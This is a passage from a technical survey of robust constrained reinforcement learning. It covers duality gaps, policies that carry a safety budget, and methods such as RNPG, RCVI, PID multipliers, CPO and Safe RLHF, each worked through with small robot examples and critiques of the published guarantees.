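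In the loading-bay example, an even draw between "never leave" and "always try to leave" has a worst-case safety value of 1/9 and a worst-case reward value of 19/11 (about 1.73). Allowing such mixtures therefore raises the best achievable reward to the dual value, which closes the gap. With a single model, the operator could replace the mixture with one stationary policy that has the same values, but with the set of models, the best stationary policy earns only 1.7.

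The definition is cautious because it evaluates each policy on the list under that policy's own worst model, as if an opponent chose the floor after seeing which policy was drawn. In a real warehouse, the floor may be the same for every policy. An average of minima is never larger than the minimum of the average, so a mixture that meets the constraint under this definition also meets it on average under any single model in the set.

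But the guarantee provides little assurance about any one trip. Half of the episodes in the example use a policy that earns no safety. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy from the mixture may violate the constraint if the operator runs it consistently, and that outcomes can vary widely.

The repair suits an operator who runs many short episodes, draws a new policy for each, and cares about total harm. A delivery fleet that makes thousands of trips a day with a limit on the number of damaged parcels is a reasonable example. Like any mixture, the repair does not suit a robot that draws only once or a device that a regulator certifies as a single policy.

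Restoring duality makes the multiplier meaningful again, but the problem remains hard to compute. In each round, the method needs the policy that maximises the robust Lagrangian for the current multiplier, and no general method replaces ordinary dynamic programming for this step. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence if the learner can find that policy, but they give a complete algorithm only for contamination sets with a failure state.

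### Policies that remember

The robot could also carry out the even draw at the loading bay without a list of policies, by choosing at random on its first step and repeating that choice whenever it returns to the bay. This is a single policy, but it depends on history. It earns 1.727, while the best memoryless policy earns 1.7, so part of the apparent failure of duality comes from restricting the robot to memoryless policies.

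Ganguly and Ghosh prove that an optimal policy can need memory when a constraint is combined with an uncertainty set. By contrast, a CMDP with one model always has an optimal stationary policy. Grand-Clément shows that a robust MDP with an (s, a)-rectangular set and no constraint has one too, and that it can even be deterministic.

Their example can be restated as a robot's trip with two legs. On the first leg, the robot passes through a busy corridor or a quiet one, each with a nominal probability of one half. The busy corridor earns a reward of 1, and the quiet one earns a safety signal of 1. On the second leg, the robot chooses to drive fast, for a reward of 1, or slowly, for a safety signal of 1. The threshold is b = 1. Only the corridor probabilities are uncertain, and a total variation set of radius ρ lets each one move by up to ρ in either direction.

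A robot that remembers which corridor it came through can drive slowly after the busy one and fast after the quiet one. (The text of Ganguly and Ghosh appears to swap these two actions.) Every trip then earns a reward and a safety signal of exactly 1, whatever the probabilities are. No policy whose safety value is at least 1 under every model can have a reward value above 1, because reward and safety add up to 2 on every trip.

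Now suppose the robot has forgotten the corridor by the last leg and drives fast with probability q. Its worst-case safety value is (½ − ρ) + (1 − q), and the constraint requires q ≤ ½ − ρ. Its worst-case reward value is (½ − ρ) + q, which is at most

1 − 2ρ.

With ρ = 0.05, forgetting reduces the reward by a tenth. Ganguly and Ghosh give the loss as ρ because they let the probability change by only ρ/2, but under their own definition of total variation it can change by ρ. At ρ = 0 the loss is zero, which agrees with the theory for a single model.

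The forgetful robot has to prepare for too many busy corridors when it computes its safety value and for too few when it computes its reward value, although both cannot be true of the same warehouse. The robot with a memory doesn't have to prepare for both, because its last leg makes up for whatever the first one lacked.

Drawing a whole policy at random does not help if the policies on the list are memoryless. A draw between "fast on the last leg" and "slow on the last leg" has the same worst-case values as the forgetful robot with the same q, so the loss is again 2ρ. The curve v is a straight line between these two policies, and there is no duality gap within the memoryless class. A method can therefore have strong duality and still return a policy that is worse than necessary.

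Storing the full history would take far too much memory, so Ganguly and Ghosh propose storing only the remaining safety budget, which is b minus the safety signal collected so far. In the example, the budget is 1 after the busy corridor and 0 after the quiet one, and the robot needs nothing else from its history. They round the budget to a grid of about 2H/ε values when the signals are not whole numbers. With H = 10 and ε = 0.5, this multiplies the number of states by 40.

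They state as a theorem that policies of this kind are always sufficient, but a small change to the example suggests that the claim is too strong. The changed example has a third, wide corridor that earns 1 of both signals, and the three corridors are equally likely, with ρ = 0.1. A robot that drives fast after the quiet corridor and slowly after the other two earns a reward of 1 on every trip. Its safety signal is 2 after the wide corridor and 1 otherwise, so its worst-case safety value is 1 + 1/3 − 0.1 ≈ 1.233.

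Suppose that is the threshold. The quiet and wide corridors leave the same safety budget, so a robot that remembers only its budget has to treat them alike. The best reward it can guarantee is about 0.96. To earn the full reward of 1, it would also have to remember its reward so far.

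## Methods for meeting the constraint under the worst model

Adding the worst-case reward value to a multiple of the worst-case safety value fails because the two come from different models. Newer methods keep the two values separate. Most compare them and improve whichever is worse, and one gives the policy a record of how safe the trajectory has been so far. Their guarantees are weaker than those for a single model. Kitamura and colleagues have withdrawn one guarantee, and the others depend on conditions that many problems do not meet.

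V_r and V_c now stand for worst-case values. For the two-speed robot, with the engineers' pessimistic figures, they are

V_r = 0.4 + 0.6q and V_c = 0.85 − 0.45q.

With b = 0.8, the best safe policy is q = 1/9, for a reward value of 0.467.

### Guessing a reward level and testing it

Kitamura and colleagues (2024) turn the problem into a series of yes-or-no questions. Given a guess y, is there a policy with a worst-case reward value of at least y and a worst-case safety value of at least b? To answer, they minimise the larger of the two shortfalls:

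min over π of max( y − V_r(π), b − V_c(π) ).

Such a policy exists exactly when the minimum is zero or less. The highest y for which one exists is the best safe reward value. The learner finds it by binary search, which halves the range of possible values at each step. Optimisation theorists call this reformulation the epigraph form.

For the robot, the range starts as 0 to 1 and the first five questions go like this:

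| Guess y | Best q for the test | Larger shortfall | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.143 | 0.0143 | no |
| 0.25 | 0 | −0.05 | yes |
| 0.375 | 0.024 | −0.0393 | yes |
| 0.4375 | 0.083 | −0.0125 | yes |
| 0.46875 | 0.113 | 0.0009 | no |

The best safe reward value must therefore lie between 0.4375 and 0.46875, as it does.

EpiRC-PGS solves each subproblem by taking gradient steps on whichever shortfall is currently larger. It never adds the two gradients, so they cannot cancel as they can in the Lagrangian. The paper claimed that about ε⁻⁴ worst-case evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to bring both the lost reward and the constraint violation within ε.

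A binary search never returns to a range it has discarded, so one wrong answer can spoil the result. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* that the search works only with exact estimates, which are unattainable in a large state space. The robot example suggests that the search can tolerate small errors. If an error of 0.015 changes the first answer to "yes", the search discards everything below 0.5, gets a "no" to every later guess, and ends just above 0.5 with q ≈ 0.143. That policy violates the constraint by 0.014, about the size of the error. Noise can reverse an answer only when the larger shortfall is close to zero, and the guess is then usually close to the true value.

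A test can also wrongly reject a guess because the gradient steps stop at a bad policy. The rejected guess may be far below the reward the robot could safely earn, and no guarantee limits the lost reward to the size of an estimation error.

### How the test gets stuck

Kitamura and colleagues (2024) withdrew the ε⁻⁴ guarantee because gradient steps can stop at a bad policy. The error in their proof concerned policies at which several models tie for the worst. Gradient steps can stop at such a policy if some weighted average of the tied models' gradients gives no direction of improvement. The proof wrongly assumed that one of those gradients must then give no direction of improvement on its own. Gradients can cancel in an average even when none of them is close to zero, as −1 and 1 do.

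The same first author, with different colleagues, then found a small problem in which this happens. In the robot example, the warehouse has two corridors. In one of them, forklifts hit any robot that waits, and the robot then ends up in the other corridor, which is harmless. The engineers don't know which corridor is which. Waiting in the harmless corridor has no effect. Driving on never harms the robot and always leaves it in the forklift corridor. The robot starts in each corridor with probability 0.45 and in a collision with probability 0.1, and γ = 0.9.

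A robot that always drives on has an expected discounted number of collisions of 0.1, all from the start, while a robot that always waits has 0.505. Small changes cannot improve the waiting robot's worst case. Suppose it begins to drive on occasionally in the first corridor. If the forklifts are there, collisions fall at a rate of about 0.04 per unit of probability, because driving only delays the next wait. If the forklifts are in the other corridor, collisions rise at a rate of about 7.3, because driving takes the robot from safety to a place where it will wait and be hit. The worst case therefore gets worse, and by symmetry it also gets worse if the robot begins to drive on in the second corridor instead. To improve, the robot has to change its behaviour a great deal in both corridors at once.

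Kitamura and colleagues (2026) prove that gradient descent with a small step size η, started at "always wait", never moves more than 3η away. In each round it follows the gradient of the currently worst model, so it keeps shifting a little probability in one corridor and then reversing the shift. Using one gradient at a time avoids the cancellation in the Lagrangian, but the method still gets stuck near "always wait".

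The paper also gives two conditions under which gradient descent reaches the best policy. The first is that every policy has only one worst transition model. The second is that one of a policy's worst models is at least as bad as the others for every state and action, so the same policy changes are improvements under all of them. Unconstrained problems with an (s, a)-rectangular set meet the second condition. A designer can also meet both conditions by penalizing the adversary for each departure from the nominal model, for example in proportion to the KL divergence, which makes the worst model unique.

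If either condition holds and the process can start in any state, the ε⁻⁴ rate holds again, but the other factors in the bound are enormous. With 10 states, all equally likely at the start, 5 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the bound is about 10²⁸ updates, leaving out numerical constants.

Both conditions tend to fail when there is a constraint. The best safe policy typically has equal reward and safety shortfalls. The worst model for reward and the worst model for safety are then both active, and they may differ even if each is unique.

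### Penalising the larger of two losses

Ganguly and colleagues drop the binary search. They fix a large number κ and solve a single problem:

minimise over π the maximum of (1/(1−γ) − V_r(π)) / κ and b − V_c(π).

The first term is the difference between the largest possible total reward and the policy's total reward, divided by κ. (The paper works with costs, which here are 1 minus the reward and 1 minus the safety signal, and writes λ for κ, although κ is not a multiplier.) While the second term, the violation, is larger, the learner improves safety. Once the policy is safe, the second term is zero or negative and only reward matters.

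The minimiser π̂ earns at least as much as π*, and it violates the constraint by at most ε if

κ = 2/((1−γ)ε).

The proof compares π̂ with π*. Since π* is safe, its second term is at most zero, and its first term is at most 1/((1−γ)κ) = ε/2, so the objective at π* is at most ε/2. The violation of π̂ must be less than ε, because otherwise its objective would be at least ε and π̂ would not be the minimiser. The first term at π̂ is at most the objective at π̂, which is at most the objective at π*. The objective at π* equals its first term, so π̂ loses no more reward than π* does.

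The argument bounds the violation by ε/2, so half the stated κ would be enough. It doesn't require strong duality, a bound on the multiplier, or a margin.

For the robot, the two terms are (0.6 − 0.6q)/κ and 0.45q − 0.05. They are equal at q ≈ 0.216 for κ = 10, which gives a worst-case violation of 0.047, and at q ≈ 0.123 for κ = 100, which gives 0.0053. With the simulator's nominal figures, the violations would be 0.039 and 0.0044. When the constraint binds, the max form always allows a small violation in exchange for more reward, as the squared penalty does. A shortfall penalty with a large enough weight gives no violation.

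The loading-bay example, where strong duality fails, shows the advantage. With κ = 100 and b = 1/9, the max form has a single minimiser at x ≈ 0.457. The minimiser is close to the best policy, x = 8/17 ≈ 0.471, and violates the constraint by 0.003. The designer also doesn't have to work out the weight that a shortfall penalty would need, which is above 2.7 in this example.

### The algorithm and its conditions

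The proof applies to the exact minimiser, which the learner still has to find. In each round, the algorithm, robust natural policy gradient (RNPG), evaluates both worst-case values and picks the larger of the two terms. It then finds the worst model for that term and takes a natural policy gradient step under it, using the reward if the first term is larger and the safety signal if the second is. After the last round, it returns the policy that had the smallest objective value.

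Ganguly and colleagues state two guarantees:

- If π* exceeds the threshold by a known slack ξ, the gap is at most ε and there is no violation after order ε⁻²ξ⁻² rounds.
- Without any slack, the gap and the violation are both at most ε after order ε⁻⁴ rounds.

The difference comes from κ. An error of ε in the reward value changes the objective by only ε/κ, so the learner must minimise the objective to within ε/κ. Its error in the objective falls like 1/√T over T rounds, so it needs order κ²/ε² rounds. This is order ε⁻²ξ⁻² when κ is of order 1/ξ, and order ε⁻⁴ when κ is of order 1/ε.

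For the first guarantee, the learner replaces b with b + ξ and sets κ to 2/((1−γ)ξ) for ξ up to 1. The guarantee assumes that π* has enough slack to meet this tighter constraint. This is much stronger than assuming a positive Slater constant, which only requires that some policy has slack. If π* itself has slack, then all policies close to it are also safe, and none of them earns more because π* is the best safe policy. So π* is a local optimum of reward alone. Kitamura and colleagues (2026) show that for an (s, a)-rectangular set, every local optimum of worst-case reward is global, provided the process can start in every state. π* therefore earns as much as the best policy with no constraint, which means the theorem that rules out violation covers only problems in which the constraint doesn't lower the best achievable reward.

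The robot's constraint is not of this kind, since q = 1/9 meets the threshold exactly. If the engineers ran the algorithm anyway with ξ = 0.02, it would target q ≈ 0.079, with a worst-case safety value of 0.814 and a reward value of 0.447. Assuming slack that does not exist has the same effect as tightening the threshold. It prevents the violation but lowers the reward by 0.02, and a smaller ε does not reduce the loss.

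Both guarantees need two more assumptions. One is that some β below 1 satisfies

γ·P(s′ | s, a) ≤ β·P⁰(s′ | s, a)

for every model P in the set. Ganguly and colleagues describe it as a ban on next states that the nominal model rules out, but it demands much more. No model may raise any transition probability by more than a factor of β/γ, which is less than 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, a collision that has a 10 per cent chance in the simulator can have a chance of at most 10.1 per cent in the warehouse. The robot's pessimistic figures raise the collision chance for slow driving from 0.10 to 0.15, which would require γ to be below 2/3.

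The other assumption is that a single policy minimises the objective from every starting state. Even an ordinary CMDP usually has no such policy. The proof also seems to need a stronger assumption. It relies on the chosen policy being at least as good in every state on the one signal the learner is currently improving, but the stated assumption only compares the larger of the two terms.

The bound contains a factor of (1−β)⁻², which is at least (1−γ)⁻² because β cannot be smaller than γ. The theorem for known slack is printed with a further factor of (1−γ)⁻², but substituting κ into the rate from the proof gives (1−γ)⁻⁴ instead. With 10 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9, β = 0.95, ε = 0.5 and ξ = 1, the bound is then about 260 million rounds, ignoring constant factors, for a set of models that may raise transition probabilities by less than 6 per cent.

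### RNPG in experiments

The experiments used far fewer rounds, far larger perturbations and no knowledge of ξ. Ganguly and colleagues compared RNPG with the epigraph method on four small tasks. In river-swim, a swimmer moves between six islands, and the far bank has the largest reward and the greatest danger. Garnet is a randomly generated MDP, here with 15 states and 20 actions. The other two tasks are 16-cell grids, one representing a frozen lake with random obstacles and the other a city where a robot collects rubbish.

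All the experiments used κ = 50. Since γ was 0.99, values could reach 100, so the theory guarantees only that the best policy for this κ violates the constraint by at most 2. In river-swim, RNPG was the only method to stay within the limit, while the epigraph method earned the most reward but clearly broke the constraint. In Garnet and on the frozen lake, all the methods met the constraint and RNPG earned the most reward. In the rubbish task, the epigraph method again broke the constraint.

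RNPG was also faster. These are the running times of the epigraph method, at three discount factors, as multiples of RNPG's time:

| Task | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| River-swim | 3.9 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Garnet | 3.7 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Frozen lake | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Rubbish collection | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

RNPG ran at γ = 0.99, so the middle column is the fair comparison. (The paper's text gives higher figures in places, such as nearly eight times for Garnet.) The epigraph method took 1,000 gradient steps, in ten rounds of binary search with 100 steps each, so that all methods would make the same number of updates. The speed-up therefore reflects faster steps and is little evidence of whether the number of steps a task needs scales as ε⁻² or ε⁻⁴. With only 100 steps per round, the epigraph method may have stopped some rounds before converging.

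To find the worst model, the experiments multiply the nominal probability of each next state by exp(−V(s′)/C) and rescale, where V(s′) is the value of that state and C is a constant. This formula applies when the adversary is penalized for departing from the nominal model, and a smaller C means a harsher adversary. C ranged from 0.02 to 0.1. At C = 0.1, if one next state is worth 1 less than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of about 22,000, whereas the theorem at γ = 0.99 allows a factor of 1.01. The experiments therefore don't test the theorem, although it is encouraging for practice that RNPG still found safe policies.

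For large state spaces, Ganguly and colleagues replace the tables with learned value functions, though no theorem covers this version. If the value is a weighted sum of features, and the uncertainty set limits how far each feature's average can shift, the worst-case expected value of the next state is the nominal one minus ρ‖w‖, where w contains all the weights except the constant term. The learner can therefore compute the worst case from nominal samples by subtracting an amount that grows with how strongly value depends on the state. For neural networks, they subtract an analogous term based on the network's parameters. On Cartpole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, their method met the constraint and a robust version of CRPO did not. The epigraph method did much worse on Cartpole than on the small tasks, which they attribute to noise in its binary search.

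### Switching under the worst model

Ma and colleagues, who found the loading-bay counterexample, extend CRPO to a set of models in their rectified robust policy optimisation. Like CRPO, the method switches between reward steps and safety steps, and it needs neither a multiplier nor duality. In the loading bay, small steps would raise x to 8/17 and keep it there, because as x increases, worst-case safety rises steadily and worst-case reward falls.

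It is less clear whether the method is guaranteed to get near the best policy in a bounded number of rounds. Ganguly and colleagues claim that robust CRPO may have no such guarantee even with finitely many states, but a later paper by Ganguly and Ghosh lists Ma and colleagues among those who bound the number of rounds. One likely difficulty is that the proof for a single model adds up the progress made in reward and safety rounds, weighting each state by how often π* visits it. With a set of models, those frequencies depend on which model is worst, and the worst model changes with the signal and the round.

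Kitamura and colleagues (2026) classify Ma and colleagues' setting as one that includes problems that are NP-hard even to solve approximately. A guarantee of polynomially many rounds that are each quick to compute, for every (s, a)-rectangular set and any number of constraints, would therefore imply P = NP. If Ma and colleagues' guarantee is correct, it must rely on further conditions. RNPG's guarantees do, so they don't contradict the hardness result. In the hard problems, the adversary can send the agent with certainty to any one of many states, a far greater change than RNPG's condition on β allows.

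### Planning with the remaining safety budget

All these methods search for memoryless policies. Ganguly and Ghosh instead plan with the remaining safety budget as part of the state. Their algorithm, robust constrained value iteration (RCVI), is for tasks with a fixed horizon of H steps.

It draws N next states from a simulator for every step, state and action, estimates the nominal model, and puts an uncertainty set of known radius ρ around the estimate. It then works backwards from the last step. For each state, budget and action it computes two numbers:

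- the worst-case reward still to come;
- the worst-case final surplus, which is the safety still to come minus the remaining budget.

A small linear program then finds the action probabilities that maximise the first number while letting the second fall below zero by no more than an allowance for estimation error. With one constraint, the solution needs to mix at most two actions.

On the two-leg trip with b = 1, only slow driving gives a surplus of zero after the busy corridor, but fast driving is acceptable after the quiet one. So the program finds the best policy, which earns 1 on every trip.

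With total variation or chi-squared sets, the algorithm needs about

SAH⁵/ε²

samples to keep the gap and the violation within ε. For chi-squared sets there is an extra factor of 1 + ρ. The proof follows the errors backwards from the last step. Suppose that N is large enough for each worst-case average over next states to be off by at most e. Changing the future values by some amount changes their worst-case average by at most the same amount, so errors add up without growing, and the total error at the first step is at most He. The allowance in the linear program is e for the last step, 2e for the one before, and He for the first. The estimated surplus of the chosen policy is therefore at least −He, and its true surplus is at least −2He.

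The allowance keeps π* acceptable in the estimated model, so the chosen policy's estimated reward is at least as high as that of π*. Each policy's value differs by at most He between the estimated and true models. The reward gap and the constraint violation are therefore each at most 2He, and keeping both within ε requires e = ε/(2H). Since values can be as large as H, estimating an average to within ε/(2H) takes about 4H⁴/ε² samples. The remaining factor of H arises because the transition probabilities may differ at each step.

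With 10 states, 5 actions, H = 10 and ε = 0.5, this comes to 20 million samples before constants. The bound by HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues for a single model gives 2 million for the same sizes. For KL sets the theorem has a different bound, of order

S²A²H⁴/(ρ²p²ε²),

where p is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. If some collision has a chance of one in a thousand, the factor 1/p² is a million. The bound also grows without limit as ρ shrinks, although the problem then approaches an ordinary CMDP, so its dependence on ρ must come from the proof technique.

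By this measure RCVI compares well with the policy-gradient methods, which must re-estimate worst-case values in every round. For RNPG without slack, each estimate must be accurate to order ε², which takes about ε⁻⁴ samples, and there are ε⁻⁴ rounds, so the total is of order ε⁻⁸ samples. Ganguly and Ghosh give the same figure as a minimum for the earlier methods.

### What the budget costs

The budget increases the number of samples by at most a logarithmic factor, because it falls by a known amount at each step and the learner can use the same samples for every budget. The difficulty is computation. For fractional safety signals, Ganguly and Ghosh round each budget up to a grid with spacing ε/H, which makes the safety requirement stricter by at most ε in total. Budgets range from −H to H, so the grid needs 2H²/ε points rather than the 2H/ε they count. For H = 10 and ε = 0.5, that is 400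 values instead of 40, and each needs its own linear program in every state at every step. With three constraints, there would be 64 million combinations.

A more serious problem is that the program enforces the constraint from every state and every budget, while the original constraint applies only to the average over whole trips. Suppose the two corridors are known to be equally likely, and a fast second leg earns 1 after the busy corridor but only 0.2 after the quiet one. The program has the robot drive slowly after the busy corridor and fast after the quiet one, for an average second-leg reward of 0.1. The reverse would earn 0.5, and the total safety signal would still average 1, with 0 on half the trips and 2 on the other half. The theorem's gap is therefore meaningful only relative to policies that meet the constraint from every point of the trip. Some operators may want this stricter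 constraint, since it stops safe trips from compensating for dangerous ones.

The program can also break the constraint when a safe policy exists. If the threshold for the same trip is raised to 1.4, always driving slowly on the second leg still meets it, with an average safety value of 1.5. But after the busy corridor the robot needs 1.4 and can collect at most 1. When no action qualifies, RCVI maximises reward alone, so the robot drives fast and collects nothing. After the quiet corridor it needs only 0.4 more, so it drives slowly with probability 0.4. The average safety value is then 0.7, half the threshold. Ganguly and Ghosh say that the learner has a negligible probability of reaching states where no action qualifies, but here it reaches one on half of all trips. Picking the safest action in those states would raise the average only to 1.2. The bound on violation appears to need the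 extra condition that the threshold stays within reach from every state the robot can get into.

Memory removes one obstacle. In the hard problems that Kitamura and colleagues (2026) construct, the adversary sends the agent to one of many clauses of a logical formula. The agent picks a variable that occurs in the clause and declares it true or false. Each clause has a constraint that holds only if the declaration makes the clause true. A memoryless agent has to treat a variable the same way whichever clause it came from, so to meet all the constraints it must find values that make the whole formula true, a standard NP-hard task. With γ = 0.9 and values up to 10, the problem stays NP-hard even if constraint violations are tolerated, for any tolerance below about 0.37. An agent with memory can identify the clause from the remaining budgets and choose a value that makes it true.

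The operator can also use the budget to require that the total safety signal reach b with a given probability, by changing what counts as success at the end of the trip. This limits the share of trips that fall short of b, which a constraint on the mean cannot do.

Ganguly and Ghosh compared RCVI with RNPG and robust CRPO on river-swim and a version of Garnet with a cost ceiling, both with KL sets. In river-swim, all three ended with the same worst-case reward, so using memory did not improve it, but RCVI reached it sooner, after about 50 iterations, and met the constraint throughout. In Garnet, RCVI mostly met the constraint and the other two did not. RNPG had met the constraint in the earlier paper's Garnet, where the constraint was a floor on a utility, so its safety seems to depend on the task and the settings. The experiments did not use the kind of simulator that the theorem assumes.

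The main guarantees, as their authors state them, compare as follows:

| Method | Main conditions | Lost reward | Violation | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epigraph search, Kitamura and colleagues (2024) | exact worst-case values | ε, withdrawn | ε, withdrawn | ε⁻⁴ evaluations, withdrawn |
| RNPG with known slack, Ganguly and colleagues | π* exceeds b by ξ; models very close to the nominal one; one policy best from every start | ε | none | order ε⁻²ξ⁻² rounds |
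| RNPG without slack, Ganguly and colleagues | the same, except for the slack | ε | ε | order ε⁻⁴ rounds |
| RCVI, Ganguly and Ghosh | simulator; known radius; total variation or chi-squared set | ε | ε | order SAH⁵/ε² samples |

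## Multipliers in neural-network and language-model training

Engineers mostly use multipliers to train neural networks, which the proofs described so far do not cover. The basic primal-dual loop finds the best policy for the current multiplier before changing it. Neural-network training instead takes a few gradient steps between multiplier updates, and nobody can tell how far the resulting policy is from the best one for that multiplier. The sample bounds grow with the number of states or known features, or depend on a finite list of candidate policies, so they give no useful figure for a network with billions of weights. The crude bound on λ* requires the margin ζ, and finding ζ means solving a second learning problem exactly.

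Averaging over saved policies is also impractical. For the two-speed robot with U = 3 and ε = 0.01, the theory requires about 520,000 rounds. Saving a model with seven billion parameters after each round, at two bytes per parameter, would take about seven petabytes. Keeping only a running average of the networks' weights would take far less storage, but the averaged network generally does not implement the mixture policy.

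Experimenters can estimate a trained policy's safety value by running it, but they cannot compute its sub-optimality gap because they do not know π*. They therefore report its reward and constraint violation alongside those of other methods, often including unconstrained training.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

The usual update makes the multiplier λ a running total of past shortfalls, a method control engineers call integral control. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) attributes the oscillations in constrained learning to this method.

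The robot shows the mechanism. Suppose each round moves q by 0.1 times the slope of the Lagrangian, 0.6 − 0.4λ, and moves λ by 0.1 times the shortfall, 0.4q − 0.1. Then

change in q = −0.04(λ − 1.5) and change in λ = 0.04(q − 0.25).

Each variable responds only to the other's error, so q and λ circle their target values, as before. From q = 0.5 and λ = 1.5, q swings between roughly 0 and 0.5, completing a cycle about every 157 rounds, and λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after q. Stooke and colleagues found the same lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot.

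Their remedy is PID control, which sets the multiplier from three terms:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D).

Here Δ is the current shortfall (negative if there is a surplus), I is the running total of Δ, kept at zero or above, and D is the drop in the safety value since the last round, or zero if that value rose. With K_P = K_D = 0, this is the usual multiplier update.

The proportional term K_P·Δ acts like friction. With K_I = 0.1 and K_P = 5, it immediately adds 0.5 to the robot's λ at q = 0.5, and it shrinks as q approaches the threshold. If the integral term starts at 1.5, q dips to about 0.22 and then settles at 0.25. The derivative term K_D·D raises λ while safety is still falling, before the policy reaches the threshold. The rule still needs the integral term because only that term can hold λ at 1.5 once the shortfall is zero.

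Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur a cost when they touch hazards. Raising K_I alone removed the oscillations but made λ jump between extremes and lowered the reward. Adding a proportional term damped the oscillations over a wide range of K_I while keeping the reward high. They mainly measured safety by summing the positive violations over all of training, the strong violation that Efroni and colleagues use for live learning. The proportional term reduced this sum on all four tasks for every K_I below 0.1.

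They also addressed the unknown size of λ*. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies λ* by ten, so controller settings that work for one task may fail on another. Their fix multiplies the safety gradient by the ratio of the lengths of the reward and safety gradients. For the robot, this ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which equals λ* because the weighted gradients must cancel at a constrained optimum inside the policy space. With this scaling, the best multiplier is near 1, and learning curves on a simple task hardly changed when rewards varied by a factor of 100.

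### Trust-region steps and what they achieved

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep every update safe. Each update looks for the policy with the best predicted reward among those close to the current policy and with a predicted safety value of at least b. CPO does not carry a multiplier from round to round.

The prediction uses data from the current policy π to evaluate a new policy π′. Let A be the average safety advantage of the new policy's actions in the states that π visits. The predicted change in safety value is A/(1−γ). The theorem behind CPO, which Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, restate, bounds the error of this prediction by

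2γm·D / (1−γ)²,

where D is the average total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities and m is the largest average advantage, in absolute size, in any state. The error comes from the new policy visiting different states. With γ = 0.99, m = 0.1 and D = 0.01, it could be almost 20 on a scale of 100. A real guarantee would need tiny steps.

Stooke and colleagues note that CPO's updates also need a slow line search, and that simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better in an earlier Safety Gym comparison. *Saute RL* (2022) compares CPO with an ordinary multiplier, a PID multiplier and two methods aimed at rare bad outcomes. The task is Car Goal, and the figures are costs per episode during training, so lower is safer:

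| Method | Mean | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID multiplier | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Multiplier on the tail | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| *Saute RL* | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The task scores were all between 2.7 and 3.0. The PID multiplier was not significantly better than the ordinary one, even after much tuning. It had the lowest mean cost of the three methods that constrain the mean, but the highest cost in the worst one per cent of episodes. *Saute RL*, which did best, adds the remaining safety budget to the state, as RCVI does.

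### Pessimism with learned models and noisy sensors

A robot that learns a model of its environment can also use the model's uncertainty. LAMBDA, by As and colleagues (2022), and the later ActSafe (2025) estimate safety pessimistically, using the disagreement among several plausible world models. Suppose five networks fit to the same trip records estimate the robot's safety value as 0.83, 0.81, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.74. The average is 0.792, but a learner that plans for the worst case uses 0.74 and drives more slowly. More trips should bring the five estimates closer together. However, if all five networks learn from a simulator with too much grip, their estimates will agree but be wrong.

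Sensors are another source of error. A small disturbance of what a network observes can change its action completely, so designers often penalize this sensitivity and choose the penalty's weight by trial and error. Andam and colleagues point out that this weight is a fixed multiplier on an unstated constraint. They make the constraint explicit by requiring the reward value under the worst allowed disturbance to be at least d, and they let the multiplier rise whenever the policy falls short. One of their choices for d is the previous policy's worst-case value, so that training aims never to lower that value.

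Computing the worst case takes a lot of computation, so training uses an upper bound instead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward lost to the disturbance is at most 2/(1−γ)² times the average total variation distance between the normal and the disturbed action probabilities. With γ = 0.99 the factor is 20,000, while no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is uninformative unless the average distance is below 0.005. The bound is still useful for guiding training, but it can't certify that the constraint holds when the disturbance changes the policy a lot.

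### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy is a language model, the state is a prompt, and the action is a whole response, so an episode usually has a single step. The learner does not know the reward and safety signals and has to learn both from human judgements, but there are no unknown transitions.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought the multiplier to this setting. Crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked pairs of responses, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. From the helpfulness rankings, the researchers trained a reward model in which the probability that people prefer response y to y′ is

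1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))).

Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on the harmlessness rankings in the same way, with higher scores for more harmful responses. Rankings alone don't determine which score separates safe responses from harmful ones, since adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. They therefore also used the safety labels, to push the scores of safe responses below zero and those of harmful responses above it. The safety signal in the CMDP is the negative of this cost.

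The original aim was for every response to have a cost of at most zero, but that is difficult to train, so the constraint applies to the average cost instead. Safe responses can then offset harmful ones. For example, an average of zero could come from nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9. A stricter threshold reduces such cases but cannot rule them out.

Training alternates between updating the language model with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each step, and updating λ from a moving average of the cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also read images, gives its multiplier update as

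ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·(average violation).

For small steps, 1/λ then falls by α times the violation in each round, so λ still depends on the running total of violations and can overshoot. The same violation also moves λ about 100 times less at λ = 0.1 than at λ = 1, so a long safe period, which shrinks λ, could leave the model poorly prepared for a new kind of harmful request.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Human evaluators judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. They also found the final model much more helpful. The multiplier does not explain all of the improvement, because each round added new training data and the researchers searched for prompts that made the model fail before the second and third rounds.

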